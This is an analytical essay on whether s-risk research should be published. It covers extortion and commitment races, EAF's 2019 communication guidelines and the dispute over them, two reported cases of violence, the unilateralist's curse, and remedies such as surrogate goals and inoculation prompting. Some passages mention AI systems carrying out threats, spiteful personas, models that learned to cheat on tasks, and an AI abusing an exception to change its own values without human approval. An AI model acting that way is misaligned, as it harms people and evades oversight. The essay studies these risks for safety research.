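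However, announcing a policy of refusal may not deter threats. Everyone who might face a threat has a reason to say they would refuse, so a rational threatener will discount the claim. The major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but according to the essay, only the United States and Britain have kept to it. A victim who promises to refuse and then pays may end up worse off than one who never promised. A binding commitment to refuse can also be dangerous. If the threatener has already made a binding commitment to carry out the threat, neither side can back down and the harm will follow. Clifton's worry about commitment races therefore applies to victims as well as threateners.

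A supporter of silence can reply that an altruist needs only a sentence to announce a policy against giving in to extortion, and doesn't have to publish a theory of it. This reply works well for a single person or organisation, but less well for a whole society. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that threats become pointless among people who never give in and are quick to punish extortionists, and it is hard to see how such a norm could spread without public discussion. That discussion could remain general, though. People already understand why governments refuse to pay ransoms without having seen a list of the most profitable kidnapping targets.

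The argument also depends on some threatener being able to use the idea but not having thought of it independently. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". People below it cannot apply a published finding, and people above it would have discovered the finding themselves. Publication makes the most difference to people within the zone, and the zone's size depends on the finding.

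There seem to be few actors who could use the bare idea of threatening something an altruist cares about but would not think of it themselves. Extortion is ancient, and applying it to a new victim takes little imagination. Causing an s-risk also requires enormous power, and anyone with that much power would probably have clever advisers or advanced AI to consult, so they would be less likely to have missed an idea that a handful of researchers thought of years before. Many more actors might be able to use an original technical result that they would not have found themselves, such as a new way for AI systems to make binding commitments. Shevlane and Dafoe consider an extreme case in which only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, so almost everyone who can apply it depends on its publication.

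Two of their warnings favour restraint. The first is that people who defend publication tend to think about the most capable wrongdoers, such as hostile states, and forget the larger number who are less capable. This matters less for s-risks, where less capable wrongdoers could do little unless technology eventually gives many people great power. The second is against the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same idea. They think researchers should set it aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A shared decision is possible in s-risk research because fewer than 50 people work on it, whereas in a large science the question can seem futile because no one can bind thousands of strangers.

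Researchers could make such a decision separately for each paper. The case for silence is strongest when a paper reports a new technical finding that would help someone make threats more credible or choose a target, and would give defenders little they could use soon. The case is weak when a paper says only that extortion might cause an s-risk, because any capable threatener could work that out and potential victims need to know it before they can agree to refuse demands.

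## The case for caution about readers who might turn to violence

A second reason for restraint, separate from extortion, is that the research might lead a reader to violence. Someone who reads that the future will probably contain more suffering than happiness might conclude that human extinction would be an improvement and try to bring it about. They might do this because they care about suffering as much as the author does, rather than out of cruelty or a wish for leverage over anyone.

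The two worries apply to different texts. A technical paper on how AI systems could make credible threats might help an extortionist, but it gives nobody a reason to want the world to end. An essay arguing that humanity's survival would be bad overall might give a reader that reason, though it would be little help with extortion. A researcher who took both worries seriously would have to be careful about a large part of the field.

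### The argument of the 2019 guidelines

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) made the fullest version of this argument in a private document that it drafted in March 2019 and last revised that September. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, describe three beliefs that together make people "particularly likely to engage in harmful behavior":

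- On civilisation's current course, the future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- One should always maximise expected value by one's own judgment, even against common-sense rules and the views of most other people.
- One should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

Each belief is fairly harmless without the others. A pessimist who respects ordinary moral rules will not attack anyone, and someone who expects a wonderful future has no reason to end it, even if they care little for other people's opinions. Many people also accept radical conclusions in philosophy discussions but never act on them. Vollmer and colleagues add that even a person who holds all three beliefs may never do any harm, because their actions also depend on what else they believe.

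If the danger comes from the combination, a writer could reduce it by weakening any of the three. EAF did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it considered core to effective altruism. It already argued against the second belief but expected some people to hold it anyway. That left pessimism, which EAF's own work might be spreading, so it decided to promote pessimism less and keep arguing against acting alone.

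This choice is the most questionable step in the argument. The second belief is what permits violence. The first is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment, and it might be correct. Anyone deciding whether to work on preventing extinction or improving the future has to form a view on it. EAF also didn't estimate how many people hold all three beliefs, or how far quieter writing would reduce that number.

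EAF argued that violence would fail even by the standards of someone who cared only about suffering. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. It would also ruin the reputation of everyone associated with the cause, who might lose donors, recruits and access to AI alignment researchers. EAF expected careful communication to bring benefits such as regular joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors. EAF openly intended the guidelines both as a safety measure and as a way to improve relations with the rest of effective altruism.

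### What EAF asked writers to do

EAF meant the guidelines to cover all public communication on these subjects, from personal blogs and social media to talks and academic papers. It made four recommendations.

The first was to minimise the chance that readers would contemplate causing extinction. Before publishing, authors were to imagine their least sophisticated reader, and also people who had only heard a garbled version of the text. EAF considered a text especially risky if it presented causing extinction as praiseworthy, drew attention to the option or suggested methods. If such ideas were central, the author should reconsider publishing. EAF generally preferred articles that discussed practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning "how the future could be bad overall". Authors could still send riskier work to other researchers as a PDF or shared document without putting it on the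 public internet. EAF said it had raised awareness of s-risks in this way.

Second, EAF asked authors who wanted to discuss the fundamental questions anyway to be balanced. They were to "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their position and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. Vollmer and colleagues suggested texts to cite, and noted that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. That expectation is compatible with Tomasik's estimate that colonising space would probably cause more suffering than it prevents, since a future can contain more suffering than the present and also far more happiness. But it means that the case for prioritising s-risks rests mainly on values, or on how few people work on them.

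EAF's third recommendation was to promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values, for instance by acknowledging that preventing extinction is another way to improve the long-term future. The fourth was to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where the argument needed them, and to put them in context. EAF feared that they could provoke rash decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely the worst outcomes are.

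EAF told authors not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty over cooperation if they could not reconcile the two. But a researcher who expects a terrible future can avoid saying anything false and still leave readers unaware of that expectation by writing only about remedies.

The guidelines also condemned severe violence that plainly violates common-sense morality, even in the service of a good cause. This would include robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a charity, but not stealing an unattended laptop for the same purpose, which would be wrong but not violent. EAF said that anyone who committed or advocated such violence was unwelcome in effective altruism, and asked people to report them. It said it knew of no actual cases, so the policy was precautionary.

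Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism projects, wrote a matching document for people who focus on preventing extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future containing great suffering, and to state any assumption that suffering-focused readers would dispute. He too told writers to put truth before cooperation. Several organisations, including 80,000 Hours, endorsed his document, as did Bostrom and other philosophers.

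### Knutsson's objection

Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors and a co-author of its guidelines, sent both documents to the philosopher Simon Knutsson in July 2019. Knutsson had worked for EAF's research institute and was by then a doctoral student at Stockholm University. He objected strongly, asked the institute to remove him from its website, and in October published an essay about the affair.

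Knutsson (2019) argues that private guidance about which ideas to mention suppresses legitimate philosophy. Scholars are supposed to test competing ideas in public, but an organisation with money and connections was encouraging writers, including university employees, to keep quiet about one side of a live debate, and readers had no way of knowing. The debate takes place in universities as well as on obscure websites. Knutsson mentions a philosophy professor who gave a seminar defending the claim that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall.

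One of Knutsson's own papers became part of the dispute. Critics of *negative utilitarianism*, roughly the view that reducing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, often object that it would support destroying the world. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson points out that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it seems to support killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. A journal had already accepted the paper when Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. The request was mild, but it shows how hard it is to apply the first recommendation to moral philosophy, because a paper comparing what two theories imply about killing everyone can hardly avoid drawing attention to the possibility.

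Knutsson describes two other incidents. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other executive director, told him that he might have discouraged someone from writing a forum post about the paper if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges also contacted the professor who had given the seminar. Knutsson does not know what Torges said, and accepts that a simple warning about extremists would have been fine.

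His most serious complaint concerns a grant of $1 million over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended for EAF. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated it. The foundation Good Ventures dates the award to July 2019, the month Torges sent Knutsson the guidelines. Open Philanthropy said it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work because speculative research on suffering could be counterproductive if people communicated it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar groups to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

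The public documents show the timing, Beckstead's two roles and the funder's interest in how EAF communicated, but not that the guidelines were a condition of the grant. Knutsson says he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also says someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. Outsiders have only his account of these conversations.

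Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and a spokesman replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. Torges told Knutsson that he could not share further information, and later that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with him. These refusals are frustrating, but they are weak evidence of a secret bargain, since organisations often decline to answer hostile critics.

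Knutsson's claims about motive are more speculative. He suspects that Beckstead and others may have exaggerated the danger of violence to spread their own moral views and suppress rival ones. His main argument is that they had promoted forms of utilitarianism, which can also justify killing if the results are good enough. Someone convinced that the far future could contain astronomical amounts of happiness might think almost anything is permissible to protect that future. Knutsson says he takes precautions against such people.

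This is a good argument against treating pessimism as the only dangerous belief, but it is weak evidence about anyone's motives. People can sincerely worry about one kind of extremist and overlook another. Beckstead gave the second kind some attention. He warned that discussing matters of cosmic importance in consequentialist terms could lead to harmful acts, and he recommended readings against extremism. Knutsson himself attributes no malice to EAF's staff and describes Torges as someone who wants to help those who suffer.

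Some effective altruists were unsympathetic to the essay. One wrote that guidelines against encouraging people to end the world seemed very reasonable, and complained that Knutsson had not given the people he accused a chance to respond before publishing. Knutsson responded to such criticism by saying he feared for his safety and lacked the time for a full investigation.

### EAF's replies

In December 2019, about two months after Knutsson's essay appeared, EAF published both sets of guidelines. It said that community members had asked for transparency and that it agreed with them. EAF also listed its handling of the guidelines among the year's mistakes. It said it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

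In the same annual report, EAF said that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. This supports part of Knutsson's suspicion, because EAF evidently saw a connection between careful communication and funding, even if Open Philanthropy never imposed a condition. Open Philanthropy's own statement about the grant's purpose also supports it, since an organisation that knows what a funder hopes to see may not need an explicit instruction.

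EAF defended the guidelines themselves by telling one reader that people drawn to effective altruism would find suffering-focused ethics more convincing if its supporters presented nuanced arguments and could point to a better-established body of s-risk research. It said most of the feedback it had received was positive. EAF also felt responsible for ensuring that anyone who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing would share its commitment to cooperation and non-violence.

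The same reader thought the exchange looked lopsided. Most people who hope for a flourishing future already want to avoid astronomical suffering, so they can easily mention it, but suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values. EAF answered that the requests in the two documents were fairly similar, since both included mentioning moral uncertainty and the other side's main concerns.

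That answer is fair about citations. But only EAF advised writers to consider leaving a central question out of their public work, and its claim about persuasion does not justify that advice, because a balanced discussion of whether the future will be good can persuade readers only if it is published. Still, when the reader asked whether someone could argue for giving less priority to preventing extinction, EAF said that seemed fine. It was warier about advocacy of voluntary human extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier material, depending on the framing.

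### Whether the guidelines still apply

EAF originally planned to decide at the end of 2020 whether to keep the guidelines. Its research group, which had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), postponed that decision to 2021. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, CLR extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough assessment for that year.

There is no sign that the assessment took place. In its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said that it had lacked the staff to review its policies systematically, but that it was still careful in communicating about s-risks, which limited how it could reach new people. In his review of 2023, the year Torges left, Clifton does not say whether the guidelines were renewed or ended. The last clear commitment therefore runs only to the end of 2022. CLR may have renewed it privately, let it lapse,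 or kept following it out of habit. DiGiovanni's 2023 beginner's guide would still satisfy most of the recommendations, partly because he is frank about how unlikely the worst s-risks seem.

### Two cases of violence

EAF had no case to point to when it wrote the guidelines. Since then, two episodes in the United States have been similar enough to what it feared to be worth comparing.

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism and said Bartkus held nihilistic views. Federal prosecutors later charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus chemicals for explosives, and said the two men shared *anti-natalist* and *pro-mortalist* beliefs. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, usually because life involves so much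 suffering, and pro-mortalists think it is generally better to die sooner. Park died in custody in June 2025, before a trial could test the prosecutors' account.

Bartkus resembled the reader EAF had imagined. He apparently believed that life does more harm than good, took that belief literally and acted on it against the wishes of nearly everyone. A website that news reports attributed to him also mentioned negative utilitarianism, a suffering-focused view that EAF's guidelines were meant to cover. EAF was therefore right that a person with a pessimistic philosophy can turn to violence.

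The connection to s-risk research is much weaker. Neither the FBI nor the prosecutors attributed the bombing to writing about s-risks. Bartkus objected to people having children now, which fits his choice of a fertility clinic as a target. Someone trying to prevent astronomical suffering in the distant future would have little reason to attack one. Anti-natalist ideas also have a large following online, and academic philosophers such as David Benatar have defended them in print. Even if every s-risk researcher had followed EAF's guidelines perfectly, Bartkus could have found the same ideas elsewhere.

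The second case is the group journalists call the Zizians, after blogger Jack LaSota's pseudonym, Ziz. Its members came largely from the AI safety and effective altruism communities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Authorities have linked people associated with the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord in California, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two of the group's own associates, who died in violent confrontations. Prosecutors have charged several people with murder.

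Journalists have described the group's beliefs as a mixture of radical veganism, unusual theories about the brain and an extreme interpretation of decision theory under which one should never back down from a threat. Prosecutors alleged a more ordinary motive for the landlord's killing, which was to stop him from testifying about an earlier attack on him by members of the group.

LaSota had at least encountered ideas close to agential s-risks. In a blog post, LaSota described coming to believe that hostile AI systems would torture anyone who kept trying to save the world. This resembles a thought experiment that had circulated on LessWrong since 2010, years before EAF wrote its guidelines. The post describes fear and a determination to carry on despite it. It does not connect the idea to any of the killings, and neither did prosecutors in the murder charges.

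The Zizians fit EAF's second and third beliefs much better than the first. LaSota wanted to save the world, and hardly argued that it would be better for humanity to die out. If their ideas contributed to the violence at all, the more likely causes are a readiness to override ordinary morality and a habit of following arguments wherever they seem to lead. More cautious writing about pessimism would not have changed either. This favours Knutsson's view that EAF was wrong to single out pessimism, and gives more weight to the arguments in both documents against acting alone.

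Two cases are too few to show how large the danger is. We can't observe violence that careful writing prevented, and a great many people have read pessimistic philosophy without hurting anyone. Judging from these cases, a writer loses almost nothing by leaving out methods, refusing to praise destruction and explaining why violence would probably increase suffering. Much more is lost if writers keep quiet about whether the future will be good, because other researchers need to argue about it, and neither case gives much reason to think that silence would have helped.

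## The case for open discussion, and the compromise of publishing only remedies

### Woods's argument for openness

Kat Woods, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, posted her essay *ASI Already Knows About Torture* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 December 2025. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any person.) Woods was answering people who worry that discussing threats might "give an ASI ideas", and argued that the benefits of open discussion far outweigh that risk.

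The post was not popular. EA Forum's *S-risk*, an index of posts on the subject, lists it with a score of 2, compared with 130 for DiGiovanni's beginner's guide and 294 for the announcement of Baumann's book. A copy on LessWrong had a score of −9 a day after Woods posted it. Voters did not have to give reasons, and some may have disliked only the jokey style. They were probably not objecting to all publicity about s-risks, since the guide and the book announcement also publicized the subject and scored much higher.

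Woods first argues that ordinary threats work better on most people. A president told that vast numbers of simulated beings would suffer unless he complied would dismiss the caller as crazy. A threat to an identifiable American would worry him more, because voters would care. Even a philosopher who cares about simulated minds has a family, a career and a reputation, and anyone willing to threaten simulated minds would be willing to threaten those instead.

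This is a good reason to think such threats will be rare among people today. But a threat only has to work on some targets, and the threatener chooses the target. The payoff model uses the chance that one particular victim will concede, so it doesn't matter how many other people would ignore the threat. The target might also be an AI system, since developers might build one that cares about every being that can suffer. That system would have no family or career to threaten, and it might control far more than any philosopher does, so we can infer little about it from what Woods says about presidents.

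Woods also argues that a superintelligence will need no help in thinking of threats. Woods compares worrying about giving it the idea to a snail worrying about teaching humans the advanced tactic of slime. A superintelligence will already have read about the threats of eternal torment that people have made for millennia, and about the drug cartels and authoritarian governments that routinely threaten people's families.

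How salient an idea is, as opposed to whether it is known, should matter least for a superintelligence. It could compare all its options systematically and would find extortion among them however rarely anyone had written about it. So Woods is probably right about the systems named in the title. The argument is weaker for the less capable AI systems that will come first, whose habits depend more on their training data, and for people who use AI for their own ends. It also covers only the general idea of extortion, not unpublished technical results.

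Woods doubts that a small, closed circle can deal with any complex risk. Woods thinks the few researchers involved have not made great progress, and would not want to rely on their judgment even if they had. When nobody knows which approach is right, it is safer to have many people trying different ones.

The recent experience of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) supports this to some extent. CLR says that outsiders at its February 2026 workshop on safe Pareto improvements persuaded it to put more emphasis on clarifying basic concepts and on testing AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour. It also says that its "very limited capacity" is holding back progress on the subject. But the outsiders were invited, and a group can admit more people without admitting everyone. Woods's argument therefore supports including more people more clearly than it supports full publication.

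The LessWrong post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes much further than Woods. It recommends warning the government about any hazard that at least one other person knows and then broadcasting it, arguing that shared secrets always leak. That rule fits s-risk research poorly. Roughly 40 or more people could have read the nine working papers that EAF gave to its 2019 workshops, and the field still treats some research from those years as private.

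### The unilateralist's curse

James Faville, an independent s-risk researcher who used to work for CLR, wrote the reply that recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. Faville thought Woods's arguments had merit, though they were not new, and did not know whether more openness would do good or harm overall. Faville's main complaint was that Woods had publicly urged people to treat a possible hazard more casually, under an attention-grabbing title, while other researchers still thought the precaution worthwhile. Faville suggested taking the post down until Woods had heard from more of them.

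Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed the problem behind this complaint mathematically in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that ten people all want what is best for everyone, and each can release a piece of information whose release would in fact be harmful. Each judges separately whether to release it. Nine may correctly decide to keep quiet, but if the tenth makes a mistake, the information is out. The outcome therefore depends on whoever is most optimistic about releasing it.

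If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging the release safe, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With five people it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. None of these people is reckless, since each is right nine times in ten. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each of the ten would have to cut their chance of error to about 1%.

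Bostrom and colleagues mention a possible example from 1939. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell no one, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. By confiding in colleagues, he started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat had acted for the public good throughout, but other physicists who might have made the same discovery had no say in his decision.

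One remedy is for each person to judge the idea as if everyone else had decided against publishing it, since their own decision to publish makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when both the true values of possible actions and people's errors in judging them follow a standard bell curve centred on zero. Someone acting alone should go ahead if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, each of two people only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

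The 65% figure assumes that the ten people make mistakes independently. S-risk researchers read the same essays and attend the same workshops, so they will often be wrong together. If their errors coincided perfectly, the group's chance of a wrongful release would be 10%, the same as one person's. The real figure would presumably fall in between.

The formula also fits secrets better than attention hazards, because whoever first reveals a secret does nearly all the damage. The idea that someone might threaten astronomical suffering has been public for years, and one more post draws at most a little more attention to it. Faville's complaint would therefore be very strong against someone who published a new technical finding about threats, but it is weaker against Woods, who published a policy argument and described extortion only in the most general way.

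### How silence hides the arguments against it

Faville pointed out that public debate about hazards may favour openness, because arguing that something is dangerous often requires discussing the dangerous part, which cautious people are reluctant to do. In this exchange, for example, Faville said that there were plausible counterarguments to Woods's three points but did not describe any, and Woods asked to hear some. Readers could see the reasons for openness but had to trust that there were good reasons against it.

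Private debate can instead favour caution. If sceptics share their doubts only with more worried colleagues, newcomers will learn that the field is careful but not that some of its members think it is too careful. Each sceptic may suppose that nobody else agrees. The norm could then survive long after most people had stopped believing in it, because arguing against it in public would itself count as a breach.

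People who work on preventing engineered pandemics have a similar problem. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes a "self-amplifying reticence" that drives people away from critical discussion. It suggests a manual on what is hazardous, a trusted person whom newcomers can text with questions, and a secure, moderated forum, among other measures. Suffering-risk researchers could easily copy these. CLR's 2022 footnote gave newcomers no way to tell which topics were all right to discuss.

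Bostrom and colleagues recognise that if any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides and the group does too little. Suppose ten reviewers must all approve a harmless paper, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 65%. Giving every worried colleague a veto would only replace a bias towards publishing with a bias towards withholding.

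Voting avoids both problems. If at least six of the ten had to support a harmful release, and each still had an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 7,000. The real chance would be higher, because researchers share many of their errors, but a vote would still stop one unusual opinion from settling the matter. Faville similarly advised anyone who still disagreed after talking privately to find out how opinion was divided. Woods had talked to others privately, but neither Woods nor Faville said how many people they knew of on each side, so nobody else could tell whether Woods was an outlier.

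Consultation has limits because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, sharing the relevant information may be the act in dispute. Voters would have to read a paper before deciding whether it was safe to read. With fewer than 50 people in the field, this risk is tolerable for most papers, but nearly all the voters would have chosen to work on s-risks and would probably be more worried about them than most people are.

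### A break-even test

Woods's first two arguments are reasons to think that publishing does little harm, and the third is a reason to think it does a lot of good. A simple model puts the two effects on the same scale. Let R be the risk of a catastrophe caused by threats if nobody publishes a particular paper. Publishing it makes threats more salient, which multiplies the risk by (1 + u). It also helps people build better defences, which multiplies the risk by (1 − v). The new risk is

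R(1 + u)(1 − v).

Publishing helps if this is less than R. That happens when (1 + u)(1 − v) is less than 1, which is the same as

v > u / (1 + u).

If the extra salience raises the risk by 5%, the defences have to lower the resulting risk by more than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. They have to lower it by more than a third if salience raises the risk by 50%, and by more than half if salience doubles the risk.

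R drops out of the condition, so two people who agree about u and v should agree about whether to publish, even if one thinks threats of this kind are wildly improbable and the other thinks they are quite likely. They would disagree only about how much the decision matters. Debates about secrecy often turn into debates about how likely s-risks are, but in this model that likelihood doesn't affect whether to publish.

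Nobody has measured u or v, but the test still helps to show which facts matter, such as whether anyone will adopt a defence. A modest defence that a company will use is a better reason to publish than a brilliant one that no company will use. Suppose a paper describes a method that would cut the risk by 40% if AI developers adopted it, and publishing the paper raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points. Then v is 40% of 10%, or 4%, which falls just short when u is 5%. Publication would need to raise the chance of adoption by 12.5 points to break even.

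The test compares publishing a paper with telling nobody, and those are rarely the only options. Suppose that publishing raises the risk by 5% through salience and lowers it by 10% through defences. This leaves 94.5% of the original risk, so publishing passes the test. But if the researcher could send the paper privately to the few developers able to use it, and this lowered the risk by 8% with almost no effect on salience, only 92% of the risk would remain, and private circulation would be better than publishing. Woods's argument about small circles applies to this comparison. To do better than private circulation, publication has to reach useful people whom the author could not have found by asking around.

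The model works only if the two effects act on the same risk, and they might not. Better defences could deter calculating extortionists, while greater salience could give ideas to sadists, who would not care about the defences. One would then have to calculate the two changes separately and add them. Still, u and v clearly differ between papers, and a paper about a defence can have a high v and a low u.

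### Publishing the remedy and withholding the scenario

Given that possibility, researchers could compromise by publishing their work on remedies and keeping detailed scenarios to themselves. In its 2019 guidelines, EAF already preferred articles about practical ways to reduce s-risks, though because it feared violence rather than extortion. CLR's recent publications look much like this compromise, whatever the reason. Most concern either safe Pareto improvements or the personalities that AI models acquire in training.

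A surrogate goal is the simplest remedy to explain. In the earlier example, Alice could spend $500 to wipe out Bob's $10,000, and she demanded $1,000 not to. Suppose Bob has an agent who handles such demands and gives in 70% of the time. Alice can expect to gain 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $500, or $550. Bob can expect to lose $3,700, of which $3,000 comes from the 30% chance that his agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat.

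Now Bob instructs his agent to care about a worthless clay pot exactly as much as about the $10,000, and to respond to threats against the pot in the same way. Smashing the pot would cost Alice $490, slightly less than ruining Bob would, so she threatens the pot. The agent still pays 70% of the time. When it refuses, Alice smashes the pot and Bob loses nothing he valued.

| | Alice threatens the money | Alice threatens the pot |
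|---|---|---|
| Alice's expected gain | $550 | $553 |
| Bob's expected loss | $3,700 | $700 |

Alice is slightly better off and Bob is much better off. The same would be true if the agent gave in 40% or 95% of the time, which makes this a safe Pareto improvement. Alice and Bob do not have to agree on what is fair, or even on how likely the agent is to give in.

However, a surrogate goal could leave Bob worse off if the details were wrong. If Alice could smash the pot for only $100, she would find threats worthwhile whenever she thought the chance of payment was above 9%, instead of 33%. If she expected the agent to pay 20% of the time, she would threaten the pot, even though she would not have threatened the money. Bob also has to convince Alice that his agent treats the pot like the money. If she doesn't believe it, or has never heard of surrogate goals, she will threaten the money as before.

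Few people could prove that they cared about a clay pot, but an AI system might be able to prove something similar if others could inspect how it works. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers how to give surrogate goals to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the version it uses, the agent responds equally to the original threat and to a threat against the surrogate. One could also make the agent more stubborn about the original threat, to push the threatener towards the surrogate, but that could backfire if the threatener was too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal. Unlike a commitment never to give in to any threat, a surrogate goal doesn't leave the other party worse off, so that party has no reason to resist it.

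DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example with no extortionist. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither learns of the other's commitment until it is too late. The demands add up to 120%, so they fight. They could have agreed beforehand to bargain as they otherwise would, but to settle any breakdown by simulating the war and accepting its result. Suppose, for illustration, that the sides are evenly matched and a real war would destroy 40% of the resource. Each side could then expect 30% from fighting and 50% from the simulation.

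It is less clear whether AI systems would choose to do this. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found conditions under which every party would prefer the same safe Pareto improvement, one that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands. The result assumes that the parties commit simultaneously and can check precisely how the others would have behaved in other circumstances, and it also needs assumptions about their beliefs. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda lists these as assumptions to relax or understand better.

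A remedy can also encourage risk-taking, as insurance can. An AI system that expects any failed negotiation to end in a harmless simulation may demand 60% instead of 50%. If the other side has no such arrangement, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. So publishing a remedy is not always safe, and DiGiovanni warns that attempts to promote this one could have large negative side effects.

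If superintelligence will think of every useful threat unaided, as Woods argues, it should also think of remedies such as safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni accepts that AI systems will probably use these improvements by default. The worry is that less capable systems, or the people directing them, could first make crude commitments that prevent their more capable successors from using a better method. That is a reasonable case for working on remedies now. It also slightly weakens Woods's case for openness, because the salience of threats might matter for these early systems in particular.

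DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could include good material on safe Pareto improvements in their training data. If models do pick up habits from training text about bargaining, publishing a remedy would make them more likely to use it, and withholding a description of a threat would avoid training that might make the threat more dangerous.

### Cooperative AI and model personas

Researchers can describe much of this work without mentioning astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé present their work as a contribution to *cooperative AI*, the study of how to design AI systems that interact with others in ways that benefit everyone. They introduce bargaining problems with examples from climate negotiations, nuclear proliferation and military disputes. In March 2026, a former CLR summer fellow gave a seminar on safe Pareto improvements, subtitled "Cooperative Commitments without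 Compromise" (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Fellows' Spotlight*, 2026). The foundation helped pay for CLR's unpublished experiments on spiteful AI.

This framing is accurate, since people with no interest in s-risks also have good reasons to want AI systems to avoid wars. CLR is also open about its motives, describing itself on its website as a charity "researching how to reduce risks of astronomical suffering". But the framing can affect what people work on. A researcher who joins the field to improve cooperation in general may prefer methods that help in common disputes, such as those over trade, to methods that would matter only in a rare catastrophe.

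The other main programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is about *model personas*. A persona is a bundle of character traits that tend to appear together in a language model. CLR studies how spitefulness, sadism, punitiveness and similar traits emerge and how developers can steer models away from them. It thinks an AI with a malicious persona would be an especially worrying failure in terms of s-risks. A spiteful system might carry out a threat that an indifferent one would drop, or cause suffering without making any demand. By the summer of 2026, CLR had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

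The programme has already produced a remedy that other people use. Training often teaches a model an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training examples explicitly asking for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a harmless test in which all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that Anthropic later found the method could stop models that had learned to cheat on their tasks from becoming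 more broadly malicious.

Outsiders could check this remedy and find its faults without knowing anything about s-risks, because Spanish serves as a stand-in for sadism. One fault is that when developers attach the same instruction to every training example, similar instructions can still bring out the unwanted trait later. A revised method, which trains the model on some known-safe examples with a variety of ordinary instructions, reduced this problem to the level of a model trained only on clean data.

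### Judging a remedy without its threat

Threats are harder to replace with a stand-in. Whether a surrogate goal works depends on who is making the threat and why. Alice was happy to threaten a clay pot because she only wanted money. Someone who wanted Bob to suffer would ignore the pot and go after the $10,000. To judge how much protection surrogate goals offer, a reader therefore needs to know how many of the likely threateners resemble Alice, what they would lose by making threats, and what they could find out about their targets. Most of that information is missing when an author withholds the scenarios.

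One of DiGiovanni's proposals could be hard to assess if only the remedy were published. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its own values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems had killed all humans, the surviving system would have nobody to ask, and could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect itself from further threats. DiGiovanni suggests allowing surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans, and thinks this exception would add very little danger. A safety engineer might be less sure, because a system could abuse the exception by calling any new goal a surrogate, or could wrongly conclude that no humans were available. To decide whether the exception was worth the risk, the engineer would need to know who might threaten the surviving system and what would happen if they did.

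When the agenda appeared on LessWrong, a reader who had earlier written up objections to surrogate goals asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important but was not sure what the reader had in mind. There is no sign that scenarios were withheld for secrecy. But if a specialist wanted to see more cases, an engineer new to the subject would surely want them too.

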